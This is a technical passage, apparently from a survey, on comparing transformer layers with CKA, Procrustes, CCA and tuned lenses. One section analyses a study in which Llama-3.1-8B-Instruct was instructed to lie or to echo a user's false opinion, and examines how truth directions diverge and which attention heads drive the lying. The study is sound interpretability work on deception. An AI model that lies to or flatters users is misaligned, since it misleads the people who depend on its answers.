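| the reordered ring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the ring flattened to a line | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.5 |
| the ring plus a reordered ring | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1 |

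A related method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), fits a linear map on each side so that the results correlate as strongly as possible. It is symmetric, but it ignores every invertible linear map of either table. These are the changes that each measure ignores:

| Measure | Unchanged by | Cases it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | uniform scaling | a ring in a perpendicular plane and a reordered ring |
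| CKA, Procrustes similarity | uniform scaling, rotation, reflection | a ring that persists, rotates or fades |
| R² of an affine fit | any invertible linear map of the predicting layer; rotation and scaling of the other | the same, plus a stretched ring |
| CCA | any invertible linear map of either layer | the same as for the affine fit, in both directions |

Without a notion of length, there is very little to compare. *Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) proves that if a measure compares two subspaces of one space and stays the same under every invertible change of coordinates, it can depend only on how many dimensions the subspaces share. Two planes that meet only at the origin share none, whether they are 1° or 90° apart, so such a measure could not distinguish a ring that had barely tilted from one in a perpendicular plane.

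### From neighbouring layers to distant ones

Researchers often compare each layer with the next and find high scores throughout. Whether layers 5 and 20 must also score high depends on the triangle inequality, under which the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Williams and colleagues show that Procrustes distance satisfies it. Rotating layer 5 onto layer 6 and then onto layer 7 is one way to rotate layer 5 onto layer 7, so the best direct rotation fits at least as well. This argument relies on rotations preserving distances, which linear maps in general don't do.

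Similarity scores have to be converted to angles before they satisfy the triangle inequality. If distance is defined as one minus the similarity, two steps of 10° each have length 1 − cos 10° = 0.015, but the combined 20° step has length 0.060, twice their sum. Williams and colleagues found that this distance violated the inequality for 17 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain areas and for about 10% of pairs in a large collection of image networks. Taking the arccosine of either Procrustes similarity or CKA gives a distance that satisfies it.

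The resulting guarantee is weak over many layers. A similarity of 0.99 is an angle of 8.1°, and twelve such steps could add up to more than 90°, the angle at which similarity is 0. If each step has a similarity of 0.999, or 2.6°, the guaranteed similarity after twelve steps is still only 0.86. A structure can therefore gradually become quite different even when neighbouring layers score high.

### A small circle in a large layer

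So far the tables have held only the ring. Researchers more often compare whole layers, with one row per token and everything the layer represents in the columns. Suppose ten uncorrelated dimensions vary. Eight have variance 1 and are the same in both layers. The other two have variance 0.1 each in both layers, but they hold a weekday circle in the early layer and unrelated content in the late one.

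The number of tokens cancels out of the formula, leaving

CKA = (8 × 1²) / (8 × 1² + 2 × 0.1²) = 8 / 8.02 = 0.9975.

CKA is almost 1 even though the circle is gone. Procrustes similarity and R² are also high but lower, both at 8 / 8.2 = 0.976. The circle makes up 2.4% of the layer's variance, but CKA squares the variances, which reduces the circle's weight to 0.25%. Kornblith and colleagues derive the general result that CKA compares every principal component of one layer with every principal component of the other and weights each pair by the product of their variances.

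One dominant direction can therefore keep CKA high even when all the other directions change. If a single dimension of variance 100 persists while 100 dimensions of variance 1 are all replaced, CKA is 10,000 / 10,100 = 0.990, while Procrustes similarity is 100 / 200 = 0.5. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores are only loosely related and should not be treated as interchangeable.

A whole-layer score therefore gives almost no information about a weekday circle. Comparing the weekday centroids alone removes the unrelated content but leaves only seven points in a space of thousands of dimensions.

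### Seven centroids fit any target

The exact ring in the example spans two dimensions, but measured centroids never lie perfectly in a plane. After their mean is subtracted, they span at most six dimensions, and a little noise in each centroid normally makes them span all six.

If X has rank 6, an affine map can send its seven points anywhere, not only onto a heptagon in any order, as with circular probes. Each column of X is a list of seven numbers that add up to zero. Such lists form a six-dimensional space, so the columns of X span it. The columns of Y also add up to zero, so each is a combination of the columns of X. Collecting the coefficients into a matrix W gives XW = Y exactly, so R² is 1 whether Y is a ring, a reordered ring or random numbers.

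Kornblith and colleagues prove a more general version. If a measure is unchanged by any invertible linear map, it gives the same result for every representation with at least as many dimensions as there are data points. CCA therefore gives a perfect score for any two sets of seven measured centroids.

The reordered ring shows how fragile an unregularised fit is. With the exact ring as input, R² was 0. Suppose estimation error adds a copy of the reordered pattern, with radius 0.01, to the early centroids in another plane. The affine fit multiplies this copy by 100 and reproduces the late ring perfectly, so a 1% error raises R² from 0 to 1.

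Ridge regression reduces this problem by adding a penalty λ‖W‖². A pattern whose squared singular value in X is s² keeps a fraction s² / (s² + λ) of its fitted size. The main ring has s² = 3.5 and the faint one has s² = 0.00035. With λ = 0.035, the main ring keeps 99% of its fitted size and the faint one keeps 1%. But the result now depends on λ. Williams and colleagues describe a family of measures with a similar adjustable parameter, ranging from CCA to Procrustes alignment.

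Another option is to discard the small principal components first, as SVCCA (a version of CCA for comparing networks) does. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes that this can change which subspace is being compared. More data is the better remedy where it exists, but there are only seven weekdays to compare. Kornblith and colleagues tested whether each measure could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting points. On small image networks, linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the CCA variants at most 15.1%. On translation transformers, with 75,804 tokens to compare, all the methods did reasonably well.

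### Any two regular simplexes match

Rotations are much less flexible than affine maps, and Procrustes alignment can't turn a ring into a reordered ring. It does fail to discriminate with simplexes, but for a different reason.

Let X hold the n corners of a regular simplex with side a, centred on the origin. All distances are equal, and this forces

XXᵀ = (a²/2)(I − J/n),

where J is the n × n matrix of ones. A second regular simplex Y with side b has the same matrix with b in place of a. So YYᵀ is (b/a)² times XXᵀ, which means that Y = (b/a)XR for some orthogonal R, and both CKA and normalised Procrustes similarity are 1. The labels play no part, because reordering the rows leaves I − J/n unchanged.

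In high dimensions, random unit vectors come close to forming a regular simplex by chance. The dot product of two such vectors in d dimensions has a variance of 1/d (*Epistemology of Generative AI*, 2026). For d = 4,096, the dot product is typically about 1/64 in magnitude, so the squared distance between the vectors is 2, give or take 0.03.

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) approximate the CKA of two unrelated random tables. When both tables have N points in d dimensions, the approximation reduces to d / (d + N + 1). Two such tables of seven points in 4,096 dimensions therefore score about 4,096 / 4,104 = 0.998. They also found that in brain recordings, shuffling which response belonged to which image barely lowered the score.

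#### A seven-point simplex contains three rings

Place each day on three unit circles at once, in three perpendicular planes:

(cos θₖ, sin θₖ, cos 2θₖ, sin 2θₖ, cos 3θₖ, sin 3θₖ).

Take two days that are j places apart in the week. Each circle m contributes 2 − 2 cos(2πmj/7) to the squared distance between them, for a total of

6 − 2[cos(2πj/7) + cos(4πj/7) + cos(6πj/7)].

The bracket equals −½ for every j from 1 to 6, because the seven cosines around a full cycle add up to zero, one of them is 1, and the other six form three pairs of equal values. Every two points are therefore at squared distance 7, so the seven points form a regular simplex. It combines three rings of the same size, one in calendar order, one in steps of two and one in steps of three.

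So anyone who looks for a calendar ring of weekdays will find a perfect one in some plane of any regular simplex, including the near-regular kind that random vectors make. A real ring has a larger share of the variance. The calendar ring has one third of the variance in a regular simplex and had 66% in the invented co-occurrence example.

The same decomposition gives a baseline for CKA. Comparing a pure ring with a regular seven-point simplex gives a score of 2 / √12 = 0.577 on both CKA and Procrustes similarity. The arrangement from the co-occurrence example, which is part ring and part simplex, scores 0.82. So an early layer with a clear weekday ring can score 0.58 to 0.82 when compared with seven random vectors.

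#### Removing the shared part

Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased CKA, which corrects for the contribution of each point's dot product with itself and ranges from −1 to 1. When they compared random tables of very different widths, debiased CKA stayed near zero while ordinary CKA rose towards 1. For two exactly regular simplexes, debiased CKA is undefined (0/0), which is appropriate because there is nothing in their shape to compare.

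It also gives the reordered ring a score of −0.5 instead of 0. The three rings together make a regular simplex, so their corrected matrices sum to zero. Three equally long vectors can sum to zero only if they are 120° apart, and the cosine of 120° is −0.5. The negative score reflects that neighbouring days on one ring tend to be far apart on the other.

Debiasing removes the systematic error but not the random error from having so few points. With seven points, the corrected matrices have only 14 free dimensions, so scores for unrelated random centroids still scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√14 = 0.27.

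Whitening before alignment brings the problem back in full. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) whitens two sets of states and then fits a Procrustes rotation, in order to pass a language model's final-layer states to its input layer. A flexible map helps there because the aim is to make the states readable, but the same method would be useless as a test of similarity on weekday centroids. Whitening turns any seven points in general position into a regular simplex, and any two of those simplexes match. Williams and colleagues show that CCA is the same as Procrustes alignment after full whitening, so the perfect affine fit and the perfect simplex match are the same problem.

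### An exact map does not show a causal link

Even with plenty of data and a simple map that predicts perfectly on new prompts, the later layer's structure may not come from the earlier layer's.

Let e be the embedding of a weekday's token, and suppose it stays in the residual stream. An early layer computes a ring from it, x = eA. A late layer ignores x and computes its own ring from the same embedding, y = eB. If A is invertible on the space that the weekday embeddings span, then

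y = xA⁻¹B

for every day and every prompt. The map from early to late is exact, yet deleting x would leave y untouched. Both rings have a common cause, the identity of the token. In the terms used here, the late ring is a rebuild, and if A⁻¹B happens to be a rotation, every measure described above gives the same result as for a ring that rotated.

The fit doesn't show which layer influenced the other. If B is also invertible, then x = yB⁻¹A, so the late layer predicts the early one just as well, even though the late layer can't have produced the early one.

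Two layers of a network are both functions of the same input, a fact Kornblith and colleagues touch on when they reject mutual information as a measure of similarity. The information the layers share can't exceed what either shares with that input. Strong dependence between layers is therefore normal, whichever route the information took.

Differences between prompts for the same day give weak evidence that the structure survives from layer to layer. If a sentence pushes Monday to an unusual place in both the early and late layers, the token's identity can't be the reason, because the token is the same in every prompt. But the rest of the sentence could explain both shifts. For example, a mention of a holiday might shift both rings separately, through attention at two different depths. To rule that out, a researcher has to change the early activation while keeping the whole input fixed.

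## CKA and Procrustes measured between the layers of real models

In measurements on language models, neighbouring layers are nearly always very similar. Much of this similarity comes from the residual stream, because each layer adds a fairly short vector to a long one.

### Neighbouring layers with and without the residual

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, tested how well a linear map predicts each layer's activations from those of the layer before. They used text-generating models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, among others. After centring both tables and dividing each by its norm, they computed

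linearity score = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖², over all matrices A.

Scores were close to 1 in every model, and the main reported figure was 0.99. Razzhigaev and colleagues call this a generalised Procrustes similarity, but A can be any matrix, so the score is the R² of an affine fit and stretching doesn't lower it.

The score can be high with hardly any fitting if each layer changes the activations only slightly. The later activation is h + u, where h is the earlier activation and u is the layer's update. Predicting no change leaves only u unexplained, so the score is at least 1 − ‖u‖²/‖h + u‖², which is 0.99 when updates are a tenth as long as the activations they produce. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the updates were short and offer this as a partial explanation for the high scores. When they subtracted each layer's activations from the next layer's, leaving only the update, linearity dropped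 significantly. A circle that holds less than 1% of the variance could therefore disappear between two layers without pulling the score below 0.99.

They also trained small models with a penalty that pulled neighbouring layers' activations towards the same direction. The linearity scores fell, so two layers can be closer in angle yet harder to predict from each other with a linear map. The researchers suggest that the model compensates with more non-linear processing.

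Later work also finds that the updates are much less linear than the stream, and that their linearity varies widely from block to block. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) applies the same score, with and without the residual, to models that also process images. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) fitted the best linear map to each MLP in three 12-block models. In GPT-2, R² was 0.996 for block 2 and 0.22 for block 8. In the other two models, R² ranged from 0.45 to 0.99 and from 0.37 to 0.98, and the lowest values were at different depths.

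Linear maps that fit individual blocks well can also work badly together. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that replacing the last block of Mistral 7B with a linear map raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only 1.71. Replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151, because each replacement changed the inputs to the next block, and the R² of the fits fell from 0.94 to 0.60.

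Even a small error in a linear map can matter. In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026), linear approximations to the layer updates had relative errors of 0.18 where they fitted well and 0.62 where they fitted badly. Even in the well-fitted cases, larger errors went with larger deviations in the model's output, with a correlation of 0.80.

### Growing norms and outlier dimensions

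The residual stream grows with depth, which makes late layers look more alike. Suppose every layer adds a perpendicular update of length 3. When the stream has length 10, the cosine between a layer's input and output is 0.958. When the stream has length 30, the cosine is 0.995, although the update is the same size.

*DepthBench* (2026) cites findings that neighbouring deep layers become increasingly similar, and takes this to suggest that many layers make only small refinements. That reading is partly right even if the similarity rises because the residual stream grows, since each layer rescales the stream before using it, and an update of fixed length therefore has less effect when the stream is longer. But the similarity score is misleading for a weekday circle, because a circle that appears at layer 28 can have the same radius as one that appears at layer 5 and lower the similarity far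 less.

A component that all inputs share has a similar effect on any cosine computed without centring. For example, two perpendicular unit vectors have a cosine of 0, but adding the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to both, to each of them raises the cosine to 9/10.

In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5. They used cosines between neighbouring layers to identify three phases, which they called encoding, elaboration and output preparation. They didn't subtract the mean over prompts, so the phases may describe what all prompts have in common. They also report that prompts from the same category, such as animals, move closer together in middle-to-late layers. They measure this with an index, the average distance between categories minus the average distance within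 them. As defined, the index doubles when every activation doubles, so larger activations alone could raise it. One of their controls, shuffling the category labels, can't rule this out because it brings the index close to zero whatever the scale of the activations.

Outlier dimensions, a few coordinates with far more variance than the rest, distort CKA most. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* found one in GPT-2's MLP outputs with about 100 times the median variance. If the other 767 coordinates all had the median variance, this one would account for 12% of the total variance. CKA weights coordinates by squared variance, so this one would get 93% of the weight.

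An outlier coordinate that persists between layers keeps CKA high, as any dominant direction does. If the outlier appears only in the later layer and the other 767 coordinates stay exactly the same, CKA drops to 0.27, while Procrustes similarity is 0.94.

A direction's variance doesn't show how much it matters to the model's predictions. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, eight of 768 principal directions accounted for 95% of the variance, but keeping only those eight raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

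### Experimental tests of CKA

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much of a layer can be deleted before a similarity score detects the change. They deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT base, a 12-layer text model, starting with the smallest. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the typical difference between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. At that point they tested how accurately a linear probe could still classify the sentiment of a sentence. The probe's accuracy on the intact layer was 80% (chance is 50%).

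The last two columns show how well each measure tracks probe accuracy more generally. They give rank correlations between dissimilarity and the difference in sentiment-probe accuracy, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then | Correlation, varying layer and seed | Correlation, varying deletion and seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% | 0.905 | 0.751 |
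| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% | 0.890 | 0.860 |
| PWCCA, a weighted form of CCA | about 55% | 75% | 0.829 | 0.870 |

CKA did worst on deletion, as expected from its use of squared variances, but slightly better than the others across layers. It measures the overall distance between two layers reasonably well but is poor at detecting whether a small structure is still there. PWCCA detected deletions earliest but was very sensitive to the random seed: layer 7 of one BERT was closer to every other layer of the same model than to layer 7 of a BERT trained from a different seed. This sensitivity is a serious problem when comparing models, but less of one when comparing layers within a model. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reviewed tests of this kind and found no measure that consistently beat the others.

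CKA can also collapse when very little has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, analysed what happens when a subset of the points moves a long way in one direction and the others stay put. As the distance grows, the CKA between the old and new arrangements approaches

[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D.

Here ρ is the share of points that do not move, m is their mean, and D is the effective number of dimensions, defined as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the principal variances. The formula gives the same result if ρ and m describe the points that move instead.

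If Sunday's centroid moves far away from the weekday ring while the other six stay where they were, then ρ = 1/7, both squared lengths are 1 and D = 2, so CKA falls towards √2/6 ≈ 0.24. Procrustes similarity is only a little higher, falling towards 1/√6 ≈ 0.41. With so few centroids, one bad estimate can lower both scores enough to make an intact ring look lost.

Davari and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small image classifier. They shifted the last-layer activations of one class without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly 0, although one linear classifier still sorted both versions with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activation of just one image out of 10,000 had the same effect if they moved it far enough.

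They then retrained the classifier to produce layer-to-layer CKA tables of their choice, including ones that formed pictures of a Christmas tree and a goblin. Accuracy was 85.3% to 85.7%, against 85.9% originally. In another version, the first and last layers became highly similar by CKA, with 85.4% accuracy. In one retrained network, part of a single class had moved away from everything else, much as in the theorem.

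Davari and colleagues cite a case in which a few dominant data points, without any manipulation, caused the high CKA similarity between late layers of large networks. They still largely accept the defence that nobody trains a language model to produce a chosen CKA map. They write that they don't intend to cast doubt on CKA as such, that some of the harmful changes may not arise in many applications, and that researchers should use several measures together.

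Another criticism is that similarity scores have no natural meaning. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained layer and tests whether the combined network works. The two methods sometimes disagreed considerably.

### Scores that arise by chance

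In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) explain why Murphy and colleagues found high chance scores for wide tables. For two independent tables with n rows, d₁ and d₂ columns and unit variances, the squared entries of the cross-covariance matrix sum to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average, rather than zero. Chance also inflates Procrustes similarity, which is computed from the same matrix.

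Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity score. This maximum tends to rise with the number of pairs compared, even if the layers are unrelated.

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any measure. They repeatedly shuffle which row of Y goes with which row of X, recompute the score, and set the zero point near the top of the shuffled scores. If a study reports a maximum over layers, they recompute that maximum for each shuffle too. When they used this correction to test the claim that vision and language models are converging on the same representations, the trend toward convergence largely disappeared in CKA-like measures, but inputs that were nearest neighbours in one model still tended to be nearest neighbours in the other.

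For two perfect weekday rings, 14 of the 5,040 possible shuffles match as well as the true labels, so the p-value (the share of shuffles that match at least as well) is about 0.003. For two regular tetrahedra, every shuffle matches equally well, so the p-value is 1.

More data removes most of the bias. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared layers of 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions on 25,000 inputs and found a debiased CKA of at most 0.00054 between shuffled pairs. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) also corrects for recording only some of the neurons. This is a problem with brain data but not with language models, where every coordinate is available.

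Calibration by shuffling is less informative within one model, because it tests only whether two tables are related at all, and two layers of one model nearly always are. Other baselines can help. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a score of 0.3 doesn't by itself indicate weak or strong similarity. It compares vision–language pairs with randomly initialised models and with pairs from the same modality, which reach about 0.5 on its nearest-neighbour measure. For two layers, the equivalent of the random baseline would be the same pair of layers in an untrained copy of the model.

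### Rotating layers to read a logical state

Procrustes alignment can also help researchers interpret a model's internal representations. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) trained small transformers, typically with 8 layers and 256 dimensions, to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C". Each input vector included a type embedding that marked the token's role, such as a fact or a rule's conclusion.

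The cosine between the hidden states and these type embeddings fell with depth. Vompa and Tammet then fitted a rotation from each layer ℓ to a target layer ℓ*, minimising

‖H(ℓ)R − H(ℓ*)‖ subject to RᵀR = I,

on a sample of training problems, and applied it to separate validation problems. With the input layer as the target, much of the lost similarity came back.

Part of that recovery is built into the method, because the rotation maximises similarity to the input states, which contain the type embeddings. The rotated states also separated tokens that had a given type from tokens that didn't, which is better evidence. Simple dilution by unrelated content can't explain the recovery, because no rotation would undo it. But a second copy of the type information in new directions could explain it, even if the first copy had never moved.

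With the final layer as the target, the same method gives a probe that needs no training. Vompa and Tammet compared each rotated state with the model's own output vectors for "provable" and "unprovable". When every rule had one premise, the answer to a problem of δ deductive steps became readable after about log₂ δ layers. This fits a strategy of merging rules (A→B and B→C into A→C), which doubles the number of steps covered at every layer. When every rule had three premises, the answer became readable after about δ layers, as expected if the model derives one fact after another.

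These readings depend on three assumptions, which Vompa and Tammet state openly:

- Logical properties are linearly decodable. If a layer stored provability as a combination of features that no single direction reveals, a rotation couldn't expose it, and the answer would seem to arrive later than it did.
- Deduction itself is non-linear. The method treats whatever a rotation can undo as a change of coordinates. If a layer carried out a deductive step by rotating the stream, the alignment would apply that step to earlier states as well, and the answer would seem to arrive too early.
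- The logical state stays consistent, so that facts remain facts and provable statements remain provable. If later layers dropped or reassigned these roles, the fit would match early states to late ones with a different meaning, and the readout could be wrong in either direction.

The method's consistency assumption already implies that a state persists, so the method can describe how the state moves but can't show that it persists. The choice of a rotation also needs support. Vompa and Tammet cite the near-perfect "Procrustes similarity" that Razzhigaev and colleagues found, but that score allowed any linear map, not just rotations. Oskin measured a nearly rigid rotation in 12-layer models, which is closer to what they need but comes from different models. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that their own results come from toy models on synthetic problems.

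### Truth directions that separate when a model lies

Some papers report "rotation" between two prompts rather than between two layers. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct true and false statements and told it either to answer honestly or to lie. For the honest and lying prompts separately, the paper computed a truth direction at each layer as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. It labelled statements by whether they were actually true, even when the model was told to lie.

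In early layers the two directions were roughly parallel. From about layer 9 they separated, became perpendicular, and ended up nearly opposite. The measure of this rotation is the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half, so 0 means no rotation and 2 means a complete reversal. The drop averaged 1.45 over 148 lying prompts.

In the visual perspective task, Alice and Bob face each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left, and the model is asked which side the plant is on from Alice's or Bob's point of view. The left–right directions in the two conditions also started out aligned and then separated, with an average drop of 1.40.

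Here the lying direction rotates relative to the honest direction in the same layer. If a layer applied a rotation R to the whole stream, the cosine between the two directions would stay the same, since (Ra)·(Rb) = a·b, so the measure can't detect a shared change of basis. A falling cosine also doesn't show which of the two directions moved from one layer to the next.

In fact, neither has to rotate. Suppose the stream keeps a truth component along a unit vector f, and later layers add a component along a perpendicular unit vector g for the answer that the model is about to give. Honest answers agree with the truth and lies oppose it, so the two measured directions are

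a·f + b·g (honest) and a·f − b·g (lying),

with cosine (a² − b²)/(a² + b²). This is 1 while b = 0, falls to 0 when b = a, and reaches −0.8 when b = 3a. A drop of 1.45 from perfect alignment needs b to be about 1.6 times a. The directions appear to swing round while f stays exactly where it was. In the terms used here, the truth representation would persist and the answer would be new.

Yang and colleagues do not test this possible explanation. They trained separate truth classifiers for each condition, but a test would need to check whether a single classifier along f still works in late layers under both conditions. The drop was smaller, at 1.03, when the model failed to lie, which fits the explanation, although that figure comes from only six prompts.

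The results on the control tasks are less clear than the main result. Yang and colleagues describe the same rotation for sycophancy, when they told the model to agree with a user's false opinion, with an average drop of 1.16. But drops at least that large were common when they shuffled the truth labels (p = 0.63). Hallucination was meant to show no rotation, but its drop of 0.88, though smaller, was statistically significant (p = 0.0003). The metric picks the largest of 256 differences between layers, so even random labels produce sizeable drops, and the shuffled baseline is a better guide than the raw drop. Compared with that baseline, the evidence is strong for lying and perspective but not for sycophancy.

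Yang and colleagues also copied the average outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying from a handful of heads, mostly in layers 13 to 15, pushed the answers towards lies and rotated the truth direction, while copying from randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the lying share a cause, rather than one causing the other.

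## Tuned and Jacobian lenses: learned maps between layers

CKA gives a pair of layers a single score. A learned map takes one vector at one layer, such as the Monday centroid, and estimates where the same content should lie at another layer. Most of these maps come from lenses, which are tools that turn a model's intermediate activations into words. A lens maps those activations into the coordinates of the final layer, where the model scores candidates for the next token.

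### The logit lens

A transformer computes its scores for the possible next tokens, the logits, from its final activation, which is the activation at layer ℓ plus all the later updates:

logits = W_U · norm(h(ℓ) + later updates),

where norm is the model's final normalisation step and the rows of W_U are the tokens' unembedding vectors.

The logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, sets the later updates to zero and decodes h(ℓ) as though it were the final activation:

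logit lens(h) = W_U · norm(h).

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that this assumes every layer stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output. If the weekday circle keeps its place from layer 5 to the end, the lens can return the right day. If later layers move the circle to a perpendicular plane, the layer-5 circle has no component along the output directions for days, and the lens returns unrelated words even though the circle is intact.

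Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation.

The lens also favoured some words whatever the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's own averages using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with only 0.0068 bits between two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

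### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues made two changes. They replaced the zero with a learned constant b for each layer, which stands in for what the later layers add on average. They then added a learned matrix A to convert that layer's coordinates into those of the final layer:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(A h + b).

The pair (A, b) is the layer's translator. To train it, the researchers froze the model, ran it on ordinary text, and adjusted A and b to minimise

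KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all tokens v,

where p is the model's final prediction and q is the lens's. The target is the model's own prediction, not the word that actually comes next, so the translator gains nothing from learning more about the text than the model itself has. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or 65 million tokens in total.

Every translator starts as the identity. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of the lens that computes h + W h + b, with W starting at zero. A penalty on large weights keeps pulling W back towards zero. The default is therefore that nothing has moved between the layer and the output, and training moves W away from zero only where that improves the prediction.

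The tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the logit lens throughout, and with much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also searched for the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. Removing them tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's own output too. The translator is therefore a credible guide to which directions in the activations affect the next-token prediction.

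### Covariance drift

Part of the case for the matrix A comes from how activations vary at each layer. Belrose and colleagues computed a covariance matrix C for every layer of Pythia 12B and compared layers by

tr(C₁C₂) / (‖C₁‖ ‖C₂‖).

This measure resembles CKA but compares XᵀX instead of XXᵀ, and it gives nearly opposite scores on the rings used earlier. A ring that moves to a perpendicular plane scores 0 on this measure and 1 on CKA. The reordered ring, with the days in steps of two, scores 1 on this measure and 0 on CKA, because a covariance matrix depends on which plane the points occupy but not on which day is at which point.

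Two outlier dimensions that appear at layer 4 dominated the result. Once the researchers removed them, similarity fell smoothly as the layers got further apart. The covariance at the final layer often differed sharply from that of the layers before it, which is a problem for a lens that treats every activation as if it came from the final layer.

This is the main evidence for representation drift, but it doesn't show that any structure rotated. Covariance also changes when a layer adds new content without changing the old content.

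Belrose and colleagues also tested more directly whether layers share coordinates. They used the translator trained for one layer on another and recorded how much the prediction loss rose. The rise was small for nearby layers and larger for layers with less similar covariances (a rank correlation of −0.78). Translators are therefore largely interchangeable between neighbouring layers, at least for predicting the next token. The loss also rose more when a translator trained on a layer with the outlier dimensions was used on a layer without them than in the reverse case. A couple of dimensions may therefore explain some of the apparent change of coordinates.

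### Translating a weekday circle

To use translators on the weekday circle at layers 5 and 20, a researcher can:

1. compute the centroid tables X₅ and X₂₀ from the same prompts;
2. translate them into final-layer coordinates, which gives X₅A₅ᵀ and X₂₀A₂₀ᵀ (the offsets b disappear when the means are subtracted);
3. compare the results with the plain cosine, with no further rotation.

Since the map is affine, translating an average gives the same result as averaging the translated activations. If the cosine is low before translation and high afterwards, the two translators account for the circle's movement.

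The tuned lens learns its translators from millions of tokens of general text, before anyone looks at the weekdays. This is an advantage over fitting a map to the seven weekday centroids, because an unrestricted affine map can fit seven centroids to any target. For similar reasons, one multi-layer SAE learns its latents in tuned-lens coordinates.

Two translators also give a direct map between the layers. If both send their own layer's activation to the same point, then

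A₅h₅ + b₅ = A₂₀h₂₀ + b₂₀,

and therefore

h₂₀ = A₂₀⁻¹(A₅h₅ + b₅ − b₂₀).

The matrix A₂₀⁻¹A₅ could then map a steering vector from layer 5 to layer 20. But inverting a translator can magnify its errors. If A₂₀ shrinks vectors in some direction to 5% of their length, the inverse enlarges any error in the corresponding output direction twentyfold. Comparing the circles in final-layer coordinates avoids the inversion.

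The starting assumption is also doubtful. Each translator makes the best prediction it can from its own layer, and layer 20 usually contains more of the information needed for that prediction. The two translated activations therefore need not coincide exactly, even if the weekday circle is unchanged between the layers.

### What the training loss leaves open

The loss depends on the translated activation only through the next-token probabilities. For example, multiplying A and b by the same positive number doesn't change the loss, because the normalisation step removes the overall length. The radius of a translated circle is therefore meaningful only relative to the size of the whole translated activation.

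Many other changes to A barely affect the loss. For example, in the prompt "On Monday, she missed her train", a comma is a likely next token after "Monday", and it would be just as likely after "Thursday". The day may help predict later tokens, but it hardly helps predict the comma. A translator could therefore flatten or even delete the weekday circle at this position with little effect on the loss.

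The translator could also reshape the circle. Suppose that "night" follows Friday and Saturday more often than the other days. The translator can then improve its predictions by stretching the axis that best separates those two days from the rest. The translated circle becomes an ellipse, although no layer of the model has stretched it.

Where the loss barely constrains the learned map, the result depends on the starting point, which is the identity. The translated circle then stays exactly where it was because of the initialization, so its position is not evidence that the structure persists between layers.

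This seems to happen in practice. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) trained a tuned lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the matrix A was effectively the identity, and nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the offset b, which is the same for every input. For two layers in that range, translating the centroids before comparing them would add almost nothing.

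*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) distinguishes translators with a full matrix from low-rank ones, which have far fewer parameters. Low-rank translators make the default stronger. A translator made of the identity plus a low-rank correction can only alter its input along a few directions, so by construction it leaves most possible planes for a weekday circle unchanged. The same paper describes lenses that map activations straight to token scores, which give no final-layer position for the circle.

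An affine map also can't reproduce a non-linear computation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the tuned lens misses the connection between an attention head's output and the answer if that output points towards the answer only after a later MLP transforms it.

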